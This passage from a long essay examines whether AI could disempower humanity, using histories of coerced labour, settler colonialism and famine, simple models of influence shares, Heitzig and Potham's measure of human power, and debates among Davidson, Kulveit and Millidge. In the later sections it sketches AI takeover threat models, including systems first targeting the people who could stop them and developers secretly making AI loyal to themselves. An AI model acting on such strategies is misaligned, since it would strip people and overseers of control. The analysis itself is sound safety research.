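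There is therefore fairly good evidence that oil holds back women's representation in countries that keep them out of many jobs. It is less clear that this happens because the government no longer needs women's work. Women who stay at home also have fewer chances to meet and organise, which could explain the result whether or not the government needs their work. Norway is an encouraging exception, one of seven oil producers on Ross's list where women's position improved faster than national income would predict. He credits Norway's large and varied economy, in which women already had jobs that oil did not displace.

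### When being needed leads to coercion

Oil states also contain people who do most of the work and have almost no say. Foreigners make up more than nine-tenths of Qatar's workforce, but they cannot vote or form unions, and until 2020 most needed their employer's permission to change jobs. Qatari citizens, whose labour the economy needs much less, receive free health care and well-paid government posts. Employers need foreign workers as a group, but they can send any one of them home and recruit another.

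Planters in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, depended on enslaved people's labour for about a century before they revolted in 1791. For most of that time, this dependence brought the enslaved more violence rather than more influence. By 1791 the colony had nearly half a million enslaved people, and planters worked so many of them to death that they bought about 30,000 more Africans a year to keep up production. That August, the enslaved people of the northern plain revolted and burned the plantations. They forced French officials to abolish slavery in 1793, and Haiti became independent in 1804.

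In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar explained why employers who badly need workers might enslave them. If free land is plentiful, a peasant can farm for himself and will work for a landowner only if he earns at least as much. The landowner then has no profit to live on unless he can stop the peasant from leaving. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work cannot all exist together. His main example was Russia, where the state tied peasants to their masters in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, as it was conquering vast new lands.

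Domar knew that the Black Death was a problem for his theory. The plague made labour scarce across Europe in the fourteenth century, but serfdom declined in the west. *Contagious Coercion* (2023), a study of plagues and serfdom in the Baltics, recounts that the historian Robert Brenner raised this objection against Domar in 1976.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model that allows for both results. A worker accepts a job if

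$$\text{expected pay} - c(a) \geq \bar{u} - g$$

Here *c*(*a*) is the burden of effort *a* on the worker, and *ū* is how well off the worker would be elsewhere. The employer can spend money on force, *g*, which makes refusing the job more dangerous and so lowers the pay the worker will accept. Force is worth more to an employer when the worker produces more, so coercion and effort rise together. Coercion still makes society as a whole worse off.

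When workers become scarce, their output fetches a higher price, which makes coercing them more profitable. Scarcity also improves their alternatives, which makes coercion less worthwhile. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that coercion increases only if the first effect is stronger. According to *Contagious Coercion*, this could explain why landlords in western and eastern Europe responded differently when the Black Death made peasants scarce in both. Peasants in the west could move to large, free towns, so landlords had to compete for them. Eastern Europe had fewer and smaller towns, and landlords there tightened their hold on peasants.

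Feminist writers have described a less visible kind of compulsion in unpaid care. Women do about three-quarters of this work, the International Labour Organization estimated in 2018. Few people are needed more than a baby's carer, but she cannot credibly threaten to stop, because the baby would suffer first. The economist Nancy Folbre calls such carers "prisoners of love". Icelandic women avoided this problem by leaving their children with the fathers, and only for a day. In *Wages Against Housework* (1975), Silvia Federici argued that people treat housework as part of a woman's nature, so a woman who refuses to do it seems to be failing as a woman.

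People can therefore gain when others stop needing them. A woman who has cared for a parent day and night for ten years might welcome a machine that could do half the work. The mechanical cotton picker had more mixed effects on Black sharecroppers in the American South. It spread there after the Second World War, and by the late 1960s it picked nearly all the crop. Planters who had used debt and threats to keep sharecroppers on the land no longer had any reason to do so, but they also had no reason to house them, and they evicted many.

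People on whom the powerful depended have had influence when they were hard to replace, hard to coerce, and able to hold out long enough for their threats to be believed. It has also mattered whether the person they hurt could grant their demand. Employers needed skilled workers and planters needed slaves, but a skilled worker in a town with many employers could meet all these conditions, while a plantation slave in peacetime met almost none of them.

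### People who were in the way

In *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006), the anthropologist Patrick Wolfe argued that settlers in North America and Australia wanted Indigenous peoples' land and mostly did not want their labour. Settlers therefore tried to get rid of them as peoples, by killing them, driving them out, breaking up the land they held in common, or taking their children and raising them as whites.

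Wolfe contrasts this with slavery. An enslaved woman's children made her owner richer, and Americans came to count anyone with a Black ancestor as Black. Indigenous children carried on their people's claim to land that settlers wanted, and officials counted people with white ancestors as less Indian. In 1838 and 1839, the United States forced about 16,000 Cherokees from their homes in the Southeast, and perhaps 4,000 of them died. Cotton planters moved onto much of the land that the Cherokees and their neighbours had lost, and brought enslaved Black people to work it.

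If Wolfe is right, this is a disturbing precedent for a world in which AI does the work. People whose labour nobody needs may still live on land, or use energy, that someone else wants. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and AI systems to compete for such resources.

Wolfe's contrast is too sharp in places. The historian Robin D. G. Kelley has objected that settlers in South Africa wanted both African land and African labour. Cattle stations in northern Australia also relied on Aboriginal workers, which gave them some influence. In August 1966, about 200 Gurindji stockmen, domestic workers and relatives walked off Wave Hill station. They were protesting against low pay at first, and later demanded land. They stayed away until 1975, when the Australian government returned part of the land to them. But when equal pay for Aboriginal stockmen took effect in 1968, many station owners responded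 by dismissing them and relying more on fences and helicopters.

Colonial powers in North America had also once needed Indigenous peoples. In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White described how French and British officials wanted furs and help in war from the peoples around the Great Lakes. Neither side could command the other, so they had to find terms both could accept. This ended after the War of 1812, when the Americans no longer had a rival in the region that these peoples could turn to.

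Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the milder, relative form of disempowerment by comparing humanity's future culture to Indigenous cultures today, which are vibrant but marginal. Their comparison omits how these peoples were marginalised, and that history makes it more alarming than they intend. Armies and settlers took their land, and the Canadian government banned the potlatch, a central ceremony of peoples on the Pacific coast, from 1885 to 1951. The present flourishing came afterwards, largely because people had kept their traditions alive in spite of the state.

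The comparison offers some hope, for a reason that Kulveit and colleagues do not give. In 2020, the US Supreme Court ruled that the Muscogee (Creek) reservation in eastern Oklahoma still existed for the purposes of criminal law, because Congress had never dissolved it. The Muscogee claim relied on treaties from the nineteenth century, when the United States was taking most of their land, and not on withholding labour that Oklahoma needed. Legal rights can therefore outlast the need for the people who hold them, although the Muscogee waited more than a century for the court to recognise theirs.

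### Whether need sets a limit on harm

Kulveit and colleagues also claim that being needed has protected humans from the worst outcomes, because even abhorrent systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. AI could remove this protection.

The claim is hard to reconcile with the history of famine. About a million people died in the Irish famine of 1845 to 1852, and Britain ruled all of Ireland for another seventy years. The Soviet famine of 1932 and 1933 killed at least five million people, many of them in Ukraine, while the government exported grain, but the Soviet Union lasted until 1991. For generations, Caribbean sugar planters failed to keep the people they enslaved alive, yet the planters grew rich. The word "eventually" in the claim could allow for all these cases, but a delayed effect would not have helped the people who died.

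A narrower version of the claim is more plausible. No ruler has been able to starve everyone whose work he needed, because he would have had no army, harvest or taxes. This need for labour has protected some people much better than others. In the Bengal famine of 1943, when about three million people died, the colonial government arranged cheap food for workers in Calcutta's war industries and other services it considered essential. Most of the dead were the rural poor, whose labour it thought it could spare. If machines had run the factories, the government would not have had this reason to feed Calcutta's workers either.

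## Aggregate influence and its distribution

Aggregate influence is how much influence all humans have in total, whoever holds it. The distribution of influence is how much of it each person or group has. The same distinction applies within a single population. If machines had replaced Calcutta's factory workers in 1943, the people of Bengal as a whole would have lost influence, but most of the loss would have been the workers'.

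Safety researchers can use the difference between aggregate influence and its distribution to answer the objection that marginalised groups never shared in human control. They can accept that influence has always been distributed very unequally and still warn that the total humans hold could collapse. Sociologists had a similar argument about American society in the 1950s.

### Parsons's case against C. Wright Mills

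The American sociologist C. Wright Mills, in *The Power Elite* (1956), described a small group of men whose positions let them make decisions with major consequences for everyone else. According to Summers, in *C. Wright Mills's The Power Elite*, these men held the top positions in government, the military and corporations. Mills cared more that they held these positions than how often they used them, because their failure to act could matter more than their decisions. Critics attacked the book from all sides. Adolf Berle found an uncomfortable amount of truth in it but called it an angry cartoon.

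Talcott Parsons (1957), in *The Distribution of Power in American Society*, disputed some of the facts in C. Wright Mills's book, but his more lasting criticism was that Mills treated power only as something that some people hold over others. On that view power is zero-sum, because one group gets what it wants by stopping another from getting what it wants. Parsons answered that a society also creates power, much as it creates wealth. Power, he wrote, "has to be divided or allocated, but it also has to be produced".

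Read (2012), in *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?*, explains how Parsons later developed the comparison. Depositors who trust a bank let it lend their savings to firms, and the new investment can make the whole economy richer. Citizens who trust a government commit to obeying its laws and supporting its policies, so it can do things it could not do before. Parsons's example was the New Deal of the 1930s, when the US government took on a much larger role in the economy. Power can also disappear, as credit does in a run on the banks. Parsons thought this happened in the 1950s, when Senator Joseph McCarthy's accusations of disloyalty destroyed trust in government. On his account, power is zero-sum only when a society is neither creating nor losing any.

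Read accepts that the total can vary, but he does not think this refutes C. Wright Mills. A society's power might grow while a small group takes a growing share of it. Parsons never explains how more power for the system becomes more power for the people in it, and Read compares him to an economist who can track national income but not the typical household's. Parsons also assumes that governments use collective power for shared goals. His theory therefore gives no way to distinguish such a government from a privileged group that presents its own interests as everyone's, which is what Wynter accuses Man of doing.

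C. Wright Mills mainly asked who had power, while Parsons asked how much of it there was. People who argue about AI can also miss that they are asking these two different questions. A critic who says that few people have ever steered the world and a researcher who says that soon nobody may be able to steer it could both be right.

### Collective and distributive power

The sociologist Michael Mann (2012), in *Societies as organized power networks*, a chapter first published in 1986, adopted Parsons's distinction between distributive and collective power. The encyclopedia entry *collective and distributive power* defines distributive power as A's power over B, and collective power as the power A and B have together. Mann held that people who cooperate can increase their joint power over other people or over nature. Villagers who dig a canal have collective power over the river, and a landlord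 who decides which of them gets the water has distributive power over them. Distributive power is close to what Bales calls power over someone, and collective power is a group's version of his power to act.

In *An Invitation to a Four-Network Theory of Power*, Domhoff (2012) argues that collective power came first in human history. In small hunter-gatherer bands, would-be rulers seldom lasted long because the others mocked, shunned or, if necessary, killed them. Yet the men in these bands often excluded women, for instance from the huts where they practised their religion. Domhoff concludes that male dominance is the earliest and most widespread power structure. He relies largely on anthropologists' accounts from the past 150 years, which are only indirect evidence of how people lived many thousands of years ago. The accounts do show that a group can share power widely among its men and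 hardly at all with its women.

The first states may have separated aggregate power from most people's power even more sharply. In Mann's speculative reconstruction, as Read recounts it, the states that arose in Mesopotamia, Egypt and China around 3000 BC created a great deal of collective military and economic power. But Mann suspects that most of their subjects lost power, because they could no longer escape their rulers by moving away.

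### A model of shares

Some simple arithmetic helps to keep the aggregate and the distribution apart. Let *H* be the share of all influence that humans hold, with AI systems holding the rest, and let *s* be one person's share of the human part. That person's share of all influence, *x*, is then

$$x = H \times s$$

In a hypothetical world of 100 people, one person holds 40% of all human influence, the least influential fifty hold 2% between them, and the other forty-nine hold the remaining 58%. AI systems start with no influence, so *H* is 100%. In one future, *H* falls to 10% and people divide what is left in the same proportions as before. In another, humans keep all the influence, but the most powerful person's share rises to 99% and the others divide the last 1% in their old proportions.

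| Share of all influence | At the start | AI systems take 90% | One person takes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most powerful person | 40% | 4% | 99% |
| Forty-nine in the middle | 58% | 5.8% | 0.97% |
| Poorest fifty | 2% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| AI systems | 0% | 90% | 0% |

When AI systems take 90% of all influence, everyone loses nine-tenths of what they had. The most powerful person loses 36 percentage points, while the poorest fifty people, who make up half of humanity in this example, lose 1.8 points between them. That is 2% of the total loss, so a critic could fairly say that nearly all of the loss falls on people who had much more to begin with.

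Whether to measure losses in points or proportions depends on what influence is worth to the people who have it. If every point is worth the same, the powerful suffer most. But a tenant may suffer more from losing a little influence than his landlord would from losing a lot. If halving anyone's influence is equally bad, everyone in the model suffers equally. If halving is worse for those who had less to begin with, the fifty with the least influence suffer most.

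When one person takes 99% of influence, humans still hold all of it, but the fifty keep only about a sixth of what they keep when AI systems take 90%. If the proportions among humans stayed the same, *H* would have to fall below 1.7% before the fifty did as badly.

The model needs a rule for AI systems that obey someone, and here it counts their influence as that person's. Suppose the systems that hold 90% obey the most powerful person. *H* then returns to 100%, and that person holds 94%. The forty-nine still hold 5.8% and the fifty still hold 0.2%. Their shares are the same whether the systems serve one person or nobody, although their lives might be very different, depending on the goals of that person or the systems.

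### The reply that there would be nothing to divide

One reply to the objection is that, in the model, if total human influence (*H*) is zero, everyone's influence (*x*) is zero too. No group can have more influence than all humans have together, so anyone who wants women, Indigenous peoples or the poor to have more influence needs humans to keep some.

This reply works even against the strong form of the objection, because a group with no influence can still lose the chance of ever gaining any.

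The reply establishes only that humans need to keep some influence, and a high total does not show who has it. *H* is 100% when one person holds 99% of the influence and other people hold the rest, and it would still be 100% if that one person held everything. Bales's definition of disenfranchisement also leaves out distribution, so rule by a lone dictator does not meet it. A researcher who uses the reply and then measures success by *H* alone would have to call a worldwide human dictatorship a complete success.

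The reply also does not show that the poorest fifty should always want *H* to be as high as possible. If *H* fell to 10% and people shared the remainder equally, the fifty would hold 5% of all influence, up from 2% at the start. They would break even at an *H* of 4%. Humanity as a whole can therefore lose influence without every group losing it. The model gives no reason to expect an equal split, though, and the likelihood of each pattern of loss depends on the scenario.

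### When the total is not fixed

The model treats influence as a fixed sum. The shares always add up to 100%, so AI systems can gain only what humans lose, and one person can gain only at the expense of others. Parsons would object that the total can grow. A fuller model would multiply each share by *T*, the total amount of influence in the world:

$$X = T \times H \times s$$

If AI made *T* ten times larger while *H* fell to 10%, AI systems would hold nine-tenths of all influence, but everyone could still do as much as before. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment.

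Whether people should care about their share of influence or the absolute amount they have depends on how far their aims conflict. A patient who gets a better medicine usually loses nothing when others get it too, but a better lawyer is little help to a tenant whose landlord hires one just as good. Read cites the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's view that equal powers cancel out when their owners are in conflict. If AI systems and people wanted the same land and energy, people's share of influence would matter a great deal, however large the total became.

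Political institutions can also change the total. Read cites the political theorist Mark Haugaard's point that the loser of a fair election can compete again, whereas the loser of a violent struggle may stay powerless for good. Both sides therefore have more power in the long run if they keep to the rules. Read adds that this works only if the losers have a real chance of winning later. A minority that the majority always outvotes gains little, and Black Southerners who could not vote gained even less.

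Whether or not total influence is fixed, measuring it with a single number requires adding different kinds of influence together, and the model has no method for doing so. For example, a woman may decide how her household spends its money but have no say over the laws she lives under.

### Measuring one person's power in bits

In August 2026, Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and independent researcher Ram Potham proposed a measure of human power in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. The measure allows total power to grow and takes its distribution into account. They cite Kulveit and colleagues' warning and want AI systems to preserve and increase human power, which requires a formula for it.

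The calculation starts with one person and one goal, which is any condition the person might want the world to meet. The AI system considers a wide range of possible goals, without trying to work out what the person actually wants. For each goal, it estimates how likely the person would be to attain it if they pursued it, given how other people and the system itself behave. This estimate, *C*, runs from 0 for an unreachable goal to 1 for one already attained. Delay lowers it slightly. If each step of waiting multiplies *C* by 0.99, a goal the person is sure to reach in three steps has a *C* of about 0.97.

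The person's power in bits is then

$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

The sum runs over all possible goals *g*. The exponent ζ (zeta) has to be greater than 1, which gives reliable options extra weight. Heitzig and Potham favour a value of 2, so a goal that someone would reach half the time counts for a quarter as much as one they would be certain to reach.

For a person who can choose any one of *k* outcomes and be sure of getting it, the formula gives log₂ *k* bits. Two options give one bit, four give two, and 1,024 give ten. Someone who faces the same future whatever they do has zero bits. A person who loses half their options loses one bit, whether they started with four or four thousand, so bits measure proportional losses.

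Having more options can lower a person's power as measured by *C*, because *C* allows for mistakes and a menu can be too long for someone to handle. A harder problem is that the result depends on what counts as a separate goal. If a list counts a thousand flavours of ice cream as separate goals and living in freedom as only one, a prisoner with access to all the flavours would seem powerful. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such lists can distort the measure, and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal as one remedy, though someone still has to decide how finely to divide those states.

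### Combining everyone's power in one score

Heitzig and Potham list properties that an overall score, *P*, should have, and work out which formula has them. They don't add up everyone's bits, which would give the aggregate but ignore the distribution.

*P* must depend only on how much power each individual has. It must also be anonymous, meaning that it stays the same if two people swap their levels of power. It must rise whenever someone gains power and nobody loses any. People whose power is the same in two situations must not affect which situation scores higher.

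Other requirements favour people with little power. Under inequality aversion, which Heitzig and Potham take from welfare economics, *P* rises when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, provided the second does not end up more powerful than the first. Under what they call disempowerment focus, adding a person with unlimited power to the population leaves *P* unchanged. They also want some losses to be so serious that no gain to another, equally powerful person could make up for them.

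Two more requirements are technical. Delaying all goals by the same amount must not change which of two situations scores higher. If one person acts in two unconnected settings, their total score must be the sum of their scores in each.

These requirements leave few formulas to choose from. *P* has to depend on a sum with one term for each person, and the requirement about delay allows only three kinds of term. One of them would make *P* follow the plain total of bits. Inequality aversion rules this out, because moving a bit from one person to another leaves the total unchanged. The formula that survives is

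$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

Here *Iₕ* is the power of person *h*, and ξ (xi) is any number above zero. The higher ξ is, the more *P* depends on the power of the least powerful people.

For example, when ξ is 1, a person with 1,024 sure options adds 1/1,024 to the sum, a person with two adds 1/2, and a person with no choice adds 1. The sum therefore measures how disempowered people are, and the minus sign makes *P* higher when they are less disempowered.

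Suppose one person has ten bits of influence and two others have one bit each. In one kind of loss, the powerful person falls to one bit. In another, the powerful person keeps all ten and the other two each lose their one bit.

| Bits held by the three people | Total bits | *P* when ξ = 1 | *P* when ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, 1 (at the start) | 12 | about 0 | 1.0 |
| 1, 1, 1 (the powerful person falls) | 3 | −0.58 | 0.42 |
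| 10, 0, 0 (the other two lose all choice) | 10 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 8, 2, 2 (the powerful person gives up two bits) | 12 | 0.99 | 3.0 |

The powerful person's fall removes nine of the twelve bits, which reduces the total much more than if the other two people each lose their only bit. The second loss is worse when measured by *P*, however. *P* also rises sharply when the powerful person gives up two bits and the other two gain one each, although the total does not change.

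The criticism that warnings about humanity's future are really about the powerful would be fair if the warnings relied on something like the total. It applies much less to *P*, because the losses of the powerful barely affect *P*. If the powerful person fell from ten bits to five, losing 31 of every 32 options, *P* would drop by only 0.04 when ξ is 1.

The two measures disagree only if ξ is above about 0.57. Below that, the powerful person's fall is the greater loss under *P* as well. The axioms do not fix the value of ξ, so choosing it requires a judgement about how much inequality matters.

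Setting ξ to 1 gives the weakest only limited protection, because *P* can rise even when one person loses all choice. Suppose all three people have one bit each, and one loses it while the other two go up to three bits each. *P* rises from −0.58 to −0.32. When ξ is 2, the same change lowers *P* from 0.42 to −0.04.

Heitzig and Potham prove a general rule about this. If *k* other people start with one bit each, no gain to them can make up for taking one person's last bit as long as

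$$k \leq 2^{\xi} - 1$$

When ξ is 1, the rule protects a person's last bit against gains to one other person, and when ξ is 2, against gains to three others. Protecting it against gains to everyone else alive would take a ξ of about 33. Heitzig and Potham grant that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but think the idea of minimal individual rights can justify it.

An AI system that followed their proposal would combine the future values of *P* it predicted into a long-term score, giving extra weight to periods when people had little power. It would usually choose high-scoring actions, but not always the highest-scoring one, in case the score had missed something important. Heitzig and Potham expect such a system to divide resources equally between two people unless extra resources bring disproportionately more power. So far they have analysed only small artificial examples,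 and they leave tests to later work.

### What the score leaves out

*P* measures only human power, so it can rise while the human share of all influence falls. Heitzig and Potham give the example of an AI system that does research and shares its findings, only some of which people can understand. People gain power, but the system gains more. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this would be a problem. Kulveit and colleagues would count it as relative disempowerment.

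Anonymity limits how well *P* addresses the objection about marginalised groups. If two women have one bit each and two men have ten each, *P* has the same value as it would if one woman and one man had ten bits each and the other woman and man had one each. *P* reflects that two people have little power, but not that both are women in the first case, which is the pattern feminist critics object to most.

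Calculating *P* separately for women and men would reveal the pattern. With ξ at 1, the women score about 0 and the men 9 in the unequal case, while both score about 1 in the mixed case. But someone would have to decide which groups to compare, and the formula doesn't treat sex, race or colonial status as more important than height. Critics such as Wynter should welcome one effect of anonymity, which is that a colonial governor's bits count for no more than those of a labourer who has the same number, so nobody can build Man's superior claims into the score.

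Domination affects *P* only through its effect on what people can do. Heitzig and Potham say they did not study how far one person can influence another's power. When they estimate what someone can achieve, they average over all the goals that other people might have, so *P* reflects some power that nobody uses. The master in Pettit's example, who never gives an order, still lowers the power of the person he owns, because he might have wanted to give one. But the same averaging can understate the danger from a hostile group. If nearly all the settlers in a territory want the same land, a system that averages over everything they might have wanted will overestimate the present inhabitants' safety, unless its model of the settlers' habits already includes their hostility.

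The score also handles collective action badly, because *P* has no term for what people could do together. A single bus passenger in Montgomery could achieve almost nothing by walking to work, but the boycott hurt the company because tens of thousands walked. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest measuring the power of every group by the shared goals its members could attain jointly, but they do not develop the idea. A hundred people can form more than 10³⁰ groups, so anyone who tried this would again have to choose which ones to count. Without some measure of joint power, the score would miss much of the influence that people have because others need their labour.

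*AIgemony* (Bahrami, 2025) uses the political theorist Steven Lukes's account of power, in which people have power if they can make decisions, choose which issues are discussed, or shape what others believe and want. Shaping people's wants may leave *P* unchanged, because *P* depends on goals that people might have, whether or not they have them. If a woman could win an election but grew up believing that politics is for men, *P* correctly counts the office among her options, but it doesn't capture why she never seeks it.

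*P* depends only on what people can do now, and the long-term score only on what they will be able to do later, so past injustice is not part of either. If the Haudenosaunee and the descendants of the settlers who took their land had equal power today, *P* would be the same as if nobody had taken anything. If the Haudenosaunee had less power, *P* would give a reason to increase it, but an equally strong reason to help anyone else with as little. It would give no special reason to return their land, because a claim to restitution depends on who took what from whom.

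Anyone calculating *P* must also decide whom to include. Heitzig and Potham expect disagreement about who counts as human when people apply the measure on a very large scale. Leaving someone out raises the score because it removes their term from the sum instead of counting them as powerless. When three people have ten, zero and zero bits and ξ is 1, *P* is −1.0. Leaving out one of the two people who have no choice raises it to about 0, and leaving out both raises it to 10.

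## Who would lose influence in each kind of scenario

Dividing influence into shares shows how a given loss would affect each person, but not which loss is likely. AI takeover, gradual disempowerment and extreme power concentration differ in who would lose influence, how much, and in what order.

### Losing control to AI systems

In an AI takeover, humans lose all their influence. The powerful lose the most percentage points of total influence, so by that measure the loss is mainly theirs, but everyone loses the same proportion of what they had.

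Both comparisons leave out the other things people could lose in a takeover. A woman who has never had a say in how she is governed may still have a home, a harvest and children. If AI systems killed everyone, she would lose all of these, just as a president would. Saying that she had no control to lose would be true, but it would describe very little of her loss.

People might also survive a takeover. If AI systems took much of the world's farmland and energy and left people to buy what remained, food prices would rise and the poor would probably go hungry first, as they did in Bengal in 1943. The rich could hold out longer, but only while the AI systems let them keep and spend their money. The powerful would still lose more influence than the poor.

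The order in which people would lose influence is guesswork. AI systems trying to seize control would have the most reason to start with people who could stop them, such as army commanders, heads of government and the engineers who run the computers they depend on. A farmer who grows her own food and has no internet connection might notice nothing for months. But if the systems later tried to take her land, she would have nothing to bargain with, like the Cherokees when cotton planters wanted theirs.

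An AI takeover would also remove human rulers, some of whom treat their subjects terribly. Hadshar writes in a note to her profile that it isn't obvious whether concentrated power would be much worse in the hands of humans or AI systems. Whether a takeover left people under a brutal dictator better or worse off would depend on the AI systems' goals, and those people would have no more influence over these goals than they had over the dictator.

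### Whether the powerful would lose too

Gradual disempowerment could end with all humans losing their influence or with a few keeping it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that a few would probably keep it. He accepts that people who work for a living would lose influence, but doubts that Kulveit and colleagues have shown how owners of capital and people in high office would lose theirs.

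In the economy, human wages might disappear, but some people would still own shares, factories and data centres, and AI could invest the proceeds for them. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to these owners. If the systems did earn wages, competition might push their pay down to what it costs to run them, because companies can quickly build more computers to run more AI. The systems would then have nothing to save. Governments could also tax the systems' income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

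Davidson thinks people who kept their money would also keep their influence over culture, because they would decide what sells. AI might make most of what people watch and read, and some of it might exploit their weaknesses. But the people it exploited would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were doing well.

He finds it hardest to see how the leaders of the most powerful states and AI companies would lose control. There are only a few dozen of them, and they deal with each other repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to reach and keep. They could also ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. Ordinary citizens would be much less secure, because a state that no longer needed their work would have less reason to look after them.

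Davidson therefore expects gradual disempowerment to leave a few humans in control unless AI is misaligned, meaning it fails to pursue the goals people intend. He accepts that all humans could lose influence even if AI were aligned, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Davidson made this guess without a model or data. He spent a couple of days on Kulveit and colleagues' paper and called his notes very rough. He also tried to build the best case against his own view, a scenario in which AI companies know how to make truthful AI but don't sell it, because customers prefer flattery and honest systems make the companies look bad. In the end, even the companies' owners and staff have no honest adviser. A few people still see what is happening, but they own little and lose every vote. Davidson found this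 scenario more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, because the companies' employees would have strong reasons to want truthful AI for themselves.

Davidson expects the people who already have capital and office to keep their influence and everyone else to lose theirs. If Davidson is right, critics have good reason to distrust the word "humanity", because a few people would lose nothing. But the critics would be wrong to conclude that only those who held control would lose it. The poorest half of the world's adults own about 2% of its wealth, so they would have almost nothing to fall back on when their labour lost its value.

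They could be worse off even if wealth became no more concentrated. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers and so earn the same rate of return. Each person's share of total wealth would stay roughly where it was when AI took over all work. Black Americans, for example, make up about 13% of the population but own less than 5% of household wealth, and they could no longer narrow that gap by earning more or starting businesses.

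### Whether owning capital would protect the owners

The AI researcher Beren Millidge disputes that owners would stay in control. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), he compares humanity's position to that of Europe's landed aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution. They owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new factories and railways needed huge investments, yet within one or two centuries the aristocrats had little influence. Millidge thinks humans could decline in the same way even if they owned everything at the start.

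One reason is that the most valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories, mines and railways. Today's owners may likewise hold the wrong assets if the future economy runs on computing power and AI systems. Buying a little of everything may not fully protect them, because much of the growth in such periods comes from new firms whose shares are hard for outsiders to buy.

Owners also cannot capture everything that others produce with their property. Under feudalism, a landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could set a rent that left his tenant with almost nothing. He didn't know what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the profit. Millidge expects AI systems that trade independently to keep some of their earnings in the same way and invest them.

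Even a small leak of this kind adds up. If the original owners lose a fraction λ (lambda) of the economy in each round of growth, their share after *n* rounds is

$$S_n = (1 - \lambda)^n$$

If existing owners lose 1% of their share of the economy in each round of growth, they own half the economy after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks existing owners usually capture less than half of new value, and at that rate they would own less than 1% after seven rounds. Faster growth shortens each round. This calculation assumes that each round creates enough new wealth to dwarf all earlier wealth, and that nothing flows back to the original owners. Davidson's tax on AI income would break the second assumption.

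Owners might also lose practical control before they lose ownership. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and someone who holds shares in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any one of them. AI managers would know more than human ones and act faster.

Millidge thinks people might live far better than they do now even as their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. He expects their political power to outlast their economic power. The change could take decades or centuries. Owners would therefore suffer relative disempowerment, at least at first.

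The comparison with aristocrats can also make this loss seem harmless. In a comment on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, Matthew Barnett points out that people generally don't regard the aristocracy's decline as bad, and asks whether a gradual, peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. But aristocrats lost their influence to other people, and farm labourers could gain from this because factories needed workers. An economy run by AI would not need human workers. A comment on Millidge's essay adds that aristocrats were never a single class with a common interest, and this is even truer of humanity. Most people would enter an AI economy as labourers rather than landowners, so Millidge's argument is mainly about the last humans to lose influence.

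Jan Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's post that property protects its owner only while a state enforces it. In *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, he adds that owning something often means that a state or company has a record of it in a database. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do all the work people do.) Another commenter, replying to Davidson on Kulveit's behalf, said that workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, but pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. People who lived only on investments would be as exposed as those pensioners.

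Kulveit also doubts that money gives people control over culture, because culture shapes what they want to buy. He said that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence Elon Musk's opinions, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems that make culture, and so would still control it. The participant who had spoken up for Kulveit was not reassured, because companies that compete for attention already produce clickbait and would have AI produce more.

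Holding political office might protect people's influence no better than having money. The British government, for example, collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how it spends them. Kulveit expects AI in government to serve institutions rather than the people who head them. If the US government's AI systems served the state as a whole, officials might end up approving decisions they had no real part in making. If the systems served the president personally, the president would become a dictator, which the rest of the state and the public would resist.

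Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that some leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let AI take over. Leaders who refused would fall behind those who accepted. Another commenter objected to the example of the King because British monarchs did not lose their powers quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and its allies drove out James II. Later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. If so, today's leaders might lose power only when someone could threaten them with force, which would look more like an AI takeover than a gradual loss.

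Part of the disagreement is about what counts as misaligned AI. Kulveit believes that all humans could lose influence even if AI did roughly what its developers wanted and approved. Davidson replied that he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment in that case than about AI that seeks power. Neither has much evidence beyond historical analogies, and both use the same ones. They agree that people without capital or office would lose influence, but disagree about whether the powerful would eventually lose it too.

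People without capital might still keep an income. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that nearly all rich countries support many elderly, disabled and destitute people whose labour employers don't value highly. They compare this to a stable agreement among the rich, in which each pays taxes partly because the others fund courts that punish anyone who cheats. Such an agreement could outlast the need for workers. But the recipients would have little control over it, because a basic income lets them influence companies only through the politicians they elect. People in countries without free elections don't have that influence either.

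### Power in the hands of a few people

Hadshar's September 2025 profile starts from the inequality that critics emphasise. It reports that the three richest men owned more than $1 trillion between them, but also that global income inequality was falling. She argues that AI could concentrate power much further in three ways, which would probably reinforce each other.

The most direct way to take power is to seize a government. Coups have always needed soldiers, though sometimes very few. According to Hadshar, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the coup in Ghana in 1981. Groups this small can succeed only if the rest of the army doesn't intervene. Someone who controlled an army of AI systems would not depend on that. A head of state could order the military to train its AI systems to obey him rather than the law, a developer could secretly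 make them loyal to itself, or an enemy could hack them.

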